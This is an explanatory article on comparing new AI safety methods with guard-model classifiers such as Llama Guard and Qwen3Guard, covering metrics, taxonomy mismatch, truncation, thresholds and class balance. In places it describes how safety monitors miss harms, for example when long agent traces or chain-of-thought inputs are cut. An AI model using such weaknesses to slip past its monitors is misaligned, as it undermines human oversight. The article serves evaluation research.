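# Guard models as baselines: how to compare a new safety method with classifiers built for another task

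## Guard models and their use as baselines

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels text sent to or produced by an AI system as safe or unsafe. Developers use guards to screen what users type to a chatbot, what the chatbot replies, or both. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI.

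Researchers also use guards as baselines. A paper that proposes a new way to detect unsafe behaviour has to show that it improves on an existing method, which is often a guard. But developers may have built that guard for a different task, training it on particular harms, in a particular input format, and with their own definition of unsafe. If it does badly on the new task, the older method may be weak, or the guard may just not have been built for that task.

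### What a guard takes in and returns

Llama Guard 3 8B has the usual design of a guard model. Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template used for every call. The template opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the user or the agent (the AI system that replies), followed by a list of hazard categories and the conversation. It ends with an instruction to assess only the last message from the chosen role. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the answer is "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2".

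A guard model's taxonomy is the list of categories it should flag. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card lists 14, coded S1 to S14: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. The first 13 follow a taxonomy from the MLCommons consortium. Meta added the last for AI systems that can run code, and it includes denial-of-service attacks and container escapes. Developers can rewrite the category text, but Meta trained the model on these 14. None of them covers an AI agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder.

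The correct verdict also depends on whether the guard model is classifying the user's message or the agent's reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the series, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an agent that suggests stealing one from the zoo. The model should label the user's message "safe" and the agent's reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. Meta therefore tells developers to leave the reply out when they classify a user's message, and to include both messages when they classify a reply. In a longer conversation the verdict still applies only to the last message, so a harmful reply three turns earlier should not change it.

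As well as the verdict, the model provides a score. Meta uses the probability of the first output token as the score for "unsafe", and a developer can then flag everything above a chosen threshold. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the model, documented in *Llama Guard*, returns the verdict and the category codes without the score, which is enough for filtering but not for every metric that papers report.

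### How the main families differ

A ShieldGemma prompt contains a single policy, such as the one against hate speech, and the question of whether the message violates it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No", and they compute the probability of a violation from the likelihoods of those two tokens. To get one overall verdict, they run the policies separately and keep the highest probability, so a researcher who runs only one policy tests only part of the guard.

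Qwen3Guard labels content as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Most test sets have only two labels, so evaluators must decide how to count the controversial items. Strict mode counts them as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

Prompt Guard has a much narrower job, which is to detect prompt injections (instructions that someone has planted in text an AI system will read) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to override a model's safety features). Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, so even the larger is about a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3 8B. Prompt Guard takes a string, with no template or list of categories, and labels it "benign" or "malicious". It reads at most 512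 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments. Meta also recommends fine-tuning on data from the application for the best results, but authors who run the guard off the shelf (as released) skip this step.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models have no fixed taxonomy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that they interpret a policy the developer supplies at run time and reason about it before giving a label. This removes one source of mismatch, though someone still has to write a good policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that applied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general model it is built on. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands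 of good labelled examples can do better than a model that works from the written policy alone.

### The metrics

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and a guard gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The miss rate is the remaining 0.20. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless items that the guard flags: 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

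$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71,$$

and some papers multiply it by 100.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, so they do not depend on the proportion of harmful items in the test set, but precision and F1 do. If half the test items are harmful and the guard's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, its precision rises to 0.94 and its F1 to 0.86.

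All of these numbers are also measured at one threshold, which fixes an operating point, meaning a pair of recall and false-positive rate. AUC is the area under the curve that these points trace as the threshold varies. It does not depend on any one threshold, and it equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If every score is halved, the AUC is still 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags nothing, so recall and F1 fall to zero.

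Published results show the same kind of gap. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), which introduces IBM's family of guard models, reports both F1 and AUC for rival models. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user messages to a chatbot, the original Llama Guard has an AUC of 0.955 but an F1 of only 0.596. It ranks the messages very well, so a different threshold might have produced a much better F1.

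The same paper gives ShieldGemma 9B an F1 of 0.234 on the OpenAI Moderation set, a collection of 1,680 labelled texts. Zeng and colleagues had reported 0.821 for the same model and set. They used the best possible threshold, but that probably does not explain the whole gap, because Padhi and colleagues also found a modest AUC of 0.721, and AUC does not depend on a threshold. Zeng and colleagues also gave the guard the dataset's own category definitions and presented each text as a chatbot's output instead of a user's message. Choices like these may well account for much of the difference.

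Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, which work like two thresholds. The 8B model scores 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis, another set of prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better mode for each one. A developer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels, and with either mode held fixed the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

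### An early statement of the problem

Inan and colleagues wanted to compare the first Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and with Perspective, a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The comparison was difficult because all three used different taxonomies. Perspective, for instance, had no equivalent of Llama Guard's category for guns and illegal weapons. Test sets have the same problem, since each follows the taxonomy of whoever labelled it.

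An earlier team at OpenAI had dealt with this by matching up categories wherever it could. Inan and colleagues objected that some categories have no counterpart and that other matches are subjective. Even two taxonomies that line up perfectly can draw the line between allowed and forbidden content in different places. They used these scoring rules instead:

- For an overall verdict from a tool with several category scores, they took the highest score. A tool that flags a weapons question as "violence" gets full credit.
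- For Llama Guard's score on a single category, they put only that category in the prompt. Everything else counted as a negative, including items that were harmful in some other way. They call this 1-vs-all.
- The other tools have fixed outputs, so nobody can instruct them to look for one category. For these, Inan and colleagues dropped the items that were harmful in other ways and kept only benign ones as negatives (1-vs-benign). They warn that this can remove the hardest negatives and make the results optimistic.

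The last rule, then, if anything favours the baselines. For the results they used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The scores for classifying prompts were:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

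Llama Guard leads OpenAI's tool by 0.18 on its own data and trails it slightly on OpenAI's data. On ToxicChat, which none of the three tools had trained on, it leads by about 0.04. The gap is much larger on weapons prompts, where Llama Guard scores 0.798 and OpenAI's tool scores 0.035. The full dataset has 166 weapons prompts and 7,228 safe ones, so random guessing would score roughly 0.02 under the 1-vs-benign rule. OpenAI's tool had no weapons category and was barely above chance at finding these prompts. This matters to anyone who planned to rely on it to catch weapons requests, but it is very weak evidence about whether OpenAI had a worse way of training classifiers.

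The wording of the prompt also affected Llama Guard's score. On OpenAI's dataset, it scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding category descriptions and a few examples for each raised the score to 0.872 without further training, which put Llama Guard ahead of OpenAI's tool at 0.856.

One experiment in the paper mostly avoids these difficulties. Inan and colleagues had built Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B, a general model, and they fine-tuned both on the same ToxicChat data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match what Llama 2 7B achieved with all of it. The two models had the same architecture, target policy and examples, so Llama Guard's advantage very likely comes from its earlier safety training.

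Meta repeated the warning in the model card for Llama Guard 3, saying that each guard follows its own policy and is expected to do better on test sets with a similar policy.

### Why authors choose guards as baselines

Inan and colleagues ended their paper with the hope that Llama Guard would serve as "a strong baseline", and other researchers have used it as one. Much of the appeal of guard models is practical, since their weights are public and anyone can run the same model without training it. They are also well known. The Qwen Team describes Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as "widely adopted", and the Hugging Face page for *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, recorded about 4.5 million downloads. Reviewers probably expect to see these guards too, since a paper that omits commonly used baselines looks incomplete.

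Guards are also cheap to run, at least for an experiment. Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* page lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens. Larger guards cost more, and in *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) call models of 7 to 22 billion parameters expensive to deploy at scale. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, they measured a median delay of 243 milliseconds for WildGuard and 91 for Qwen3Guard 8B, compared with 9 for the fastest of their own small classifiers. WildGuard's delay is a lot to add to every message in a busy product, but it adds up to only about twenty minutes for a test set of 5,000 items.

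Researchers also have to choose which version of a guard model to compare against, and a newer version can be a weaker baseline. Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4 on the Qwen Team's English prompt benchmarks, while Llama Guard 4, which according to NVIDIA filters images as well as text, averages 75.9.

A guard model's native task is the one its developers trained and documented it for, including its harm categories and input format. A guard scored on another task is a repurposed guard. For example, guards often score poorly on trajectories, the full records of what AI agents did during a run.

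### Two questions behind one score

Authors may use a guard as a baseline to answer either of two questions. The deployment question is whether the guard, used as shipped, would protect against the new risk, and running it off the shelf is the right way to find out. An off-the-shelf score is much weaker evidence on the method question, which is whether a new method is better than an older one given the same task definition, data and tuning.

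*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard model to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The 8B version has an average F1 of 84.09, compared with 63.25 for Llama Guard 3 8B used off the shelf. That lead of almost 21 points is useful for a developer to know when choosing which of the two to install. However, a third of the average comes from detecting refusals, meaning replies that decline the request, and Llama Guard 3 has no label for those. On the other two tasks, detecting harmful prompts and harmful responses, the lead is about 14 points.

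GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 both start from Llama 3.1 8B but had different training data, so reasoning may not explain all of GuardReasoner's lead. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned 8B models on ordinary labels, with no reasoning. On harmful responses, one such model trained on the same four source datasets as GuardReasoner scored 79.75, compared with GuardReasoner's 80.97. GuardReasoner's lead on that task was therefore 1.2 points over the model without reasoning, compared with about 16 over Llama Guard 3.

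Reasoning seems to have helped more on harmful prompts, where the same plain model scored 66.13 and GuardReasoner scored 81.09. A second plain model, trained on only one of the four datasets, scored 74.29 on those prompts. Averaged over all three tasks, GuardReasoner scored 84.04, about five points above the second plain model (78.89) and nearly 17 above the first, which was poor at detecting refusals.

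## How a mismatch between guard and task changes the score

A repurposed guard can score badly on a new task and still work as documented on its native one. Five kinds of mismatch between the two tasks affect the score:

1. Coverage: the test set includes harms that are not in the guard's taxonomy.
2. Input: the guard receives shortened text, an unfamiliar format, or text in the wrong part of its template.
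3. Output: the evaluator has to convert the guard's labels or scores into the labels of the test set.
4. Class balance: the share of harmful items determines how well a detector would score by giving the same answer every time.
5. Preparation: the authors train and tune the new method on the task but run the guard off the shelf.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a test set's harmful items that fall within the guard's taxonomy. Call it $c$. If the guard's recall is $r_{\text{in}}$ on those items and $r_{\text{out}}$ on all other harmful items, its overall recall is

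$$\text{recall} = c\,r_{\text{in}} + (1-c)\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose a guard catches 85% of the harms in its taxonomy and 5% of other harms, and its taxonomy covers 30% of the test set's harmful items (all three numbers are invented). Its recall on the test set is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.29, even though it catches most of the harms it was built to detect. If it caught every harm in its taxonomy, its recall would rise only to 0.335.

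Lowering the threshold does little to help, because AUC is also a weighted average over familiar and unfamiliar harms. If the guard scores unfamiliar harms just like harmless text, its AUC on them is 0.5. If its AUC on familiar harms is 0.95 (also an invented figure) and they make up the same 30% of harmful examples, the overall AUC is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635.

The value of $r_{\text{out}}$ is hard to know in advance. A guard that treats unfamiliar harms like harmless text will flag them at its false-positive rate. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% on English responses from Meta's own test set. At 30% coverage, those rates would give a recall of about 0.28, and more than a quarter of the catches would be unfamiliar harms that the guard flags only as often as harmless text.

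But $r_{\text{out}}$ can also be higher, because a model may put an unfamiliar harm into a category it knows. *ProGuard* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to recognise items that no longer fitted a benchmark's taxonomy after half its categories were removed. Gemini 2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force these items into the remaining categories. They are general models, but a guard that did the same would get full credit on a test that scores only "safe" or "unsafe".

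A guard can flag a harmful request under the wrong category, even when its taxonomy includes the right one. The guard in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) has 14 category scores. It catches 78.6% of harmful requests if any score can trigger a flag, and 75.3% if only the correct category's score counts.

A low-coverage guard often has few false alarms and many misses. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on about 200 items from each of six public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. ShieldGemma 9B flagged only 3.8% of the harmless items but missed 50.2% of the harmful ones. Its policy covers four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 harm categories. This fits the formula, but without a figure for coverage, it's unclear how many of the missed items fell within ShieldGemma's policy.

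Measuring coverage also takes judgement. Llama Guard 4's category for non-violent crimes includes hacking, theft and fraud, so it might or might not cover an agent that emails a password to a stranger. Meta leaves competitors' scores out of the model card because their policies typically differ.

### Input

Guards differ in which part of a conversation they judge. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4 keeps Llama Guard 3's rule that the verdict applies only to the last message from the chosen role. Meta's template for the first Llama Guard had no such limit. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and the documentation in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describe other arrangements:

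| Guard | What it judges |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Messages from the chosen role |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | The last message from the chosen role |
| Qwen3Guard | The user's latest query, or the assistant's response |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | The user's message and the agent's response, with a rating for each |

If a researcher gives Llama Guard 4 a whole conversation in which only an early message is harmful, "safe" is the correct answer under its instructions but counts as a miss on the test set.

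Agent trajectories are harder to fit into these templates. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a new guard with nine existing ones on 7,369 trajectories from six benchmarks. Several of the existing guards expect dialogue, so the researchers turned the tool calls and results into a transcript with a role label on each turn. For WildGuard and Qwen3Guard 4B, they joined all the user's turns into one request and used everything else as the response. They gave Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard 8B the whole transcript as a single user message. They acknowledge that this was an adaptation and not a native task for Qwen3Guard.

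The choice of format makes some of their results hard to interpret. Qwen3Guard 8B had an average F1 of 41.1 and the 4B version 28.2, although the two are within a point of each other on the Qwen Team's own English prompt benchmarks. Both model size and format differed between the two results, so the larger model may be better at reading trajectories, or the single-message format may have suited it.

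Unfamiliar formats can also cause false alarms. Meta optimised Llama Guard 3 for only two kinds of tool use, search and code interpreters, but agents have many other tools. In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections blocked 14 of 50 legitimate agent actions, such as writing a file or sending an email. The false-positive rate also varies with the stage of the check. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard's rate was 18.39% at the planning stage and 2.68% at the perception stage.

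Long inputs often have to be cut, and where they are cut matters. Jiang and colleagues removed the middle of trajectories that exceeded a guard's limit, to keep the original request and the final behaviour. They allowed Granite Guardian 768 tokens for the user's turns and 6,500 for the rest.

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four guards with a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor takes up to 32,768 tokens at once and reads longer inputs in overlapping windows, so it covers the whole text. The guards received only the first 16,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens of English, which is about an eighth of a 32,000-token trace. If the passage that reveals the problem is equally likely to be anywhere in the trace, and a guard catches 80% of the passages it receives (an invented figure), its recall on such traces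 would be about 10%.

#### Running a guard on every message

Researchers can get round the last-message rule by running the guard on each message and flagging the conversation if it flags any of them. But this also gives the guard many chances to raise a false alarm. If its false-positive rate on a single message is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of $n$ messages is

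$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Suppose a guard wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless messages, and a conversation counts as flagged if any of its $n$ messages is flagged. If the errors are independent, the guard flags a fraction $1-(1-f)^n$ of harmless conversations. With invented values of $f = 0.03$ and $n = 20$, a guard that looks precise on single messages would flag 46% of harmless conversations. To keep the rate for whole conversations at 5%, $f$ would have to be about 0.26%.

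Errors within a conversation are probably not independent, since a harmless discussion of crime novels may trigger the guard repeatedly. The share of conversations with a false alarm could range from 3%, if the same conversations cause all the false alarms, to 60%, if no conversation causes more than one.

Recall also rises, partly because mistakenly flagging a harmless message counts as a success if the conversation is harmful. Suppose one message in a harmful conversation of 20 is harmful, and the guard has a 50% chance of catching it and a 3% chance of flagging each of the 19 harmless messages. The recall for conversations is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.97¹⁹, or about 0.72. A researcher who reported only recall would make the guard look much better than it is.

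### Output

Evaluators have handled Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label differently. Jiang and colleagues used strict mode, which counts it as unsafe. Yan and colleagues used only the "safe" and "unsafe" labels and treated "controversial" like a failed reply.

Guards that generate text can also give empty, incomplete or malformed replies, and evaluators have to decide how to count them. Take an invented test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. The guard flags 64 of the harmful items and 8 of the harmless ones, and it gives an unreadable reply to 20 items of each kind. Its F1 depends on what happens to the 40 unreadable replies:

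| Treatment of unreadable replies | F1 |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.84 |
| Count them as "unsafe" | 0.79 |
| Count them as "safe" | 0.74 |
| Count them as wrong | 0.67 |

Leaving out replies without a valid label gives the highest score here, but it also means that guards are scored on different test items. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by requiring a valid label from every system for every trajectory. They restricted two of the guards to generating only permitted answers. For AgentDoG, a guard built for agent trajectories, they counted any reply that did not begin with "unsafe" as safe.

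Sometimes the guard's label and the test's label mean different things. Yan and colleagues asked monitors whether a chain of thought showed a particular behaviour, and some of the behaviours were harmless, such as using a certain method to solve a maths problem. The version of Qwen3Guard they used had a fixed taxonomy and could not be asked about other behaviours, so they counted its "unsafe" verdict as a "yes". Their metric multiplies recall by the share of negative items that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A guard that never flags anything scores zero, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.00 in seven of the 11 categories when the questions were specific. "Safe" is a sensible verdict on a correct maths solution, so these zeros are weak evidence about Qwen3Guard's quality as a safety classifier. On jailbreaks, which are in its taxonomy, it scored 80.53 out of 100.

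#### Default thresholds

Two guards can rank items equally well and still have very different F1 scores. Suppose the scores of both guards follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and 2 for harmful ones. Both then have an AUC of 0.92. One developer sets the default threshold at 1 and the other at 2 (again, all of this is invented):

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, half the items harmful |
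|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The second developer may simply have wanted fewer false alarms. A researcher who uses each guard's default threshold would conclude that the first guard is much better, though either could match the other with a different one.

Recalibrating a guard's probabilities can leave its operating point unchanged. Hu tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant, on six general-purpose models. This cut their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, to between a sixth and about a third of its original size. It changed none of their decisions, because log-odds above zero stay above zero.

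Choosing a new threshold requires a sample of harmless items, and the result depends on where they come from. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes guards whose thresholds were set on harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In an early version of the experiment, the harmless prompts used to retrain guards came from a different collection, OpenAssistant. The thresholds of all the retrained guards rose above 0.99, and one did worse than the guard it was based on.

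A detector can also be useless at its chosen threshold without the AUC showing it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) scores each conversation by its highest-scoring turn. In one configuration, nearly all the scores clustered just below 1.0. These scores still yielded an AUC, but at the chosen threshold the detector flagged every harmless conversation.

Readers often cannot check for such problems in published work. *Gate AI* (2026) compares results for commercial and open detectors of attacks on language models, and finds that publications usually report F1 and recall. They report the false-positive rate less often than any other metric, which makes it difficult to compare detectors at the same false-positive rate.

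### Class balance

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply the share of harmful items, $p$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A detector that flags everything has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of items that are harmful. This is 0.67 when half the items are harmful and 0.985 when 97% are. A detector that flags nothing has an F1 of zero, but its accuracy is $1-p$, or 95% if only 5% of the items are harmful. The scores of these two detectors are useful reference points for any guard's result.

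For a guard with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the general formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{pr + (1-p)f + p}.$$

The table below applies Llama Guard 4's reported English rates, $r = 0.69$ and $f = 0.11$, to test sets with invented shares of harmful items:

| Harmful share | Guard's F1 | F1 if everything is flagged | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
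| 5% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 97% | 0.81 | 0.985 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The guard behaves identically in all three rows. On the first test set it has lower accuracy than a detector that flags nothing, and on the last it has lower F1 than one that flags everything.

In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a guard could score well without telling safe trajectories from unsafe ones, because 50% to 100% of the trajectories in each of the six benchmarks are unsafe. Flagging everything would give an average F1 of 79.8, slightly above the 79.7 of the best existing guard, AgentDoG-4B. The new guard, RePolicy-4B, averages 88.2. On OpenAgentSafety, flagging everything would score 79.1, while RePolicy-4B scores 62.8 and everything else in the main comparison scores lower. Jiang and colleagues do point out that AgentHazard, which has no safe trajectories, cannot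 measure false alarms.

A guard can be useful even if its F1 is lower than that of a detector that flags everything. On OpenAgentSafety, a guard that caught half the unsafe trajectories and flagged only 2% of the safe ones would have an F1 of about 66. It would still be preferable to a detector that flags everything, which would block all of an agent's work. The low score mainly shows that F1 is a poor way to compare detectors when most items are harmful.

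Hu balanced the classes so that models could not look strong by flagging everything, and reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, flagged 85% of harmless items and 92% of harmful ones. Its F1 on the harmful class works out to about 0.67, the same as a model would get by flagging everything, but its macro-F1 was only 0.44.

Results on a balanced test set can still be misleading about deployment, where harmful items may be rare. In the test set of *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue AI agents, 8.1% of the runs are rogue. A detector based on fixed patterns had a recall of 86% but flagged 78% of the normal runs. Its precision was 0.089, barely better than picking runs at random. A language model used as a judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gave a precision of 0.60.

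The best guard can therefore change with the share of harmful items. Hu adds up the cost of errors as

$$R = (1-p)f + p\lambda m,$$

where $m$ is the miss rate and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%, while Aegis 7B, another guard, had rates of 18.7% and 16.7%. If misses and false alarms cost the same, Aegis does slightly better when half the items are harmful (0.177 against 0.197). When 5% are harmful, Llama Guard 3 costs only a third as much (0.063 against 0.186). Aegis would then be the better choice only if a miss were about 15 times as costly as a false alarm.

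### Preparation

When authors train a new method on the task and run a guard off the shelf, the difference between their scores combines two effects. Write $N$ for the new method's score, $G$ for the guard's score off the shelf, and $G^{*}$ for its score after matched fine-tuning. Then

$$N - G = (N - G^{*}) + (G^{*} - G).$$

Most papers report the left side, which is relevant to the deployment question. The method question is about $N - G^{*}$, and without matched fine-tuning, nobody knows how much of the reported lead comes from that difference.

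The ablations (tests of a system with parts removed) by Jiang and colleagues give some idea of how large these effects can be. They built RePolicy-4B from a general model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had an average F1 of 58.5 on their benchmarks without further training. Their main new idea was to teach the guard to select the relevant safety policy before giving a verdict. A version trained without policy selection scored 85.8, and the full system scored 88.2. Policy selection therefore accounts for about 2.3 points of the almost 30-point gain over the original model, and the rest comes from other parts of the training. RePolicy-4B led AgentDoG-4B by 8.5 points, and it is unclear how much of that lead would remain if AgentDoG had the same training.

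Tuning can also be unequal. Yan and colleagues trained OwlSight on 17,812 questions from the same 11 categories as their test, though from different sources. They then chose its threshold on validation data to maximise the average of its accuracy on the two classes. For the guards, they fixed the conversion from outputs to labels in advance and did not tune their thresholds. This is good practice in that it stops researchers from choosing a conversion after seeing the results, but it leaves each guard at its default operating point, while OwlSight has one chosen for the task.

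### Mismatches that raise a guard's score

Test items in a guard's training data can raise its score. Suppose the training data includes 20% of a test set's harmful items, and the guard catches all of those but only 75% of the rest (invented numbers). Its measured recall is 0.80, five percentage points higher than it would be on new items.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared the guard's training data with its benchmarks and found overlap for 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0 and 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections. The method could not detect translated copies, so the true figures may be higher. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports that a training collection contained 899 of the 900 items in a benchmark's test split. An audit found this overlap, and the benchmark did not count towards the reported results.

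Overlap is harder to establish when the training data is private. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards and found a 57.2% drop in performance on novel prompts. It suggests that guards may have been trained on public benchmarks. The novel prompts may also have been harder.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, which was not in its training data. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. A task mismatch could also explain some or all of the drop, because protectai-v2 is built to detect prompt injections and JBB-Behaviors consists largely of plain requests, harmful and harmless.

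A guard can also score well by detecting superficial differences between harmful and harmless items. If every harmful prompt in a test set is a long role-play and every harmless one is a short factual question, a guard that flags role-play will get a perfect score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes pairing prompts such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" in training to try to prevent this kind of shortcut. *Shieldstral* (2026) addresses it in the test set by asking about the same harm category for both the positive and the negative items, so a guard needs more than a general sense that a text looks unsafe to tell them apart.

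The style of the harmful items can reverse the ranking of two guards. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports how three unnamed guards handled medical-advice queries that they should have flagged. In a generic synthetic set, Guard A caught 98.3% of the queries and Guard B caught 31.6%. On queries written by people, Guard A caught 32.9% and Guard B 39.7%.

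## Comparisons run by the authors of a new guard

When authors train a new detector for a task and compare it with existing guards used off the shelf, the new detector nearly always performs better. How to interpret this result depends on each system's training data, the question in each prompt template, and how many harmless items each system flagged.

### Jailbreak detection

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested whether lightweight classifiers that run on ordinary processors can detect jailbreaks as well as neural networks that need a graphics processor. The lightweight classifiers are based on how often a prompt uses particular words or character sequences. They include a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a single boundary between the two classes, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers also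 trained Mamba-130M, a small neural network, and combined lightweight and more computationally demanding stages into a pipeline called GuardChain.

They made three test sets from nine public collections of prompts:

- D1 mixes all nine collections and splits them at random, so the training and test prompts come from the same places. The test part has 5,924 prompts, of which 3,168 are malicious.
- D2 uses four collections for training and the other five for testing. Its test part has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones.
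- D3 contains the D1 prompts with disguised spelling: digits in place of letters, typing errors and invisible characters.

Six guards ran off the shelf on all three. Their F1 scores appear below with those of Mamba-130M, which had training for the task, and of a detector that flags everything:

| System | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.757 | 0.901 | 0.527 |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 0.721 | 0.004 | 0.695 |
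| WildGuard 7B | 0.709 | 0.899 | 0.628 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 0.703 | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.437 | 0.033 | 0.373 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Flag everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

Prompt Guard has the highest F1 of any guard on D2, at 0.984, but that score doesn't show that it can tell harmless prompts from malicious ones. It flagged all 100 harmless prompts, which barely lowered its F1 because 97% of the set is malicious. Mamba-130M had a slightly lower F1 but classified 58 of the 100 harmless prompts correctly.

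On D1, four of the guards have only slightly higher F1 scores than a detector that flags everything, though they make different errors. Granite Guardian caught 95.2% of the malicious prompts but also flagged 64.5% of the harmless ones. ProtectAI's detector caught 61.0% and flagged 9.5%. Granite Guardian has the higher F1, while ProtectAI's detector has the higher accuracy (about 75% against 67%). A guard that blocks almost two thirds of harmless prompts is probably unusable for a chatbot whose users are mostly harmless.

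#### Llama Guard's score of zero

Llama Guard 3 1B caught almost nothing on any of the three sets. Majhi and colleagues call this "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure". Many of their prompts are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions and contain little openly harmful content. None of Llama Guard's 14 categories covers such attempts, so "safe" would then be the right answer under Llama Guard's own policy.

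This explanation works better for D1 than for D2. The D2 test prompts come from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mostly plain requests for harmful help, such as help building a bomb. Llama Guard 3 has categories for weapons and violent crimes, and WildGuard caught 82.7% of the same malicious prompts. A gap in the taxonomy would lower Llama Guard's recall on D2, but it can hardly explain a recall of zero. Majhi and colleagues rule out an error in reading the model's output, but something else in the set-up may have gone wrong, so it would be unwise to cite the zero as a measure of Llama Guard's coverage.

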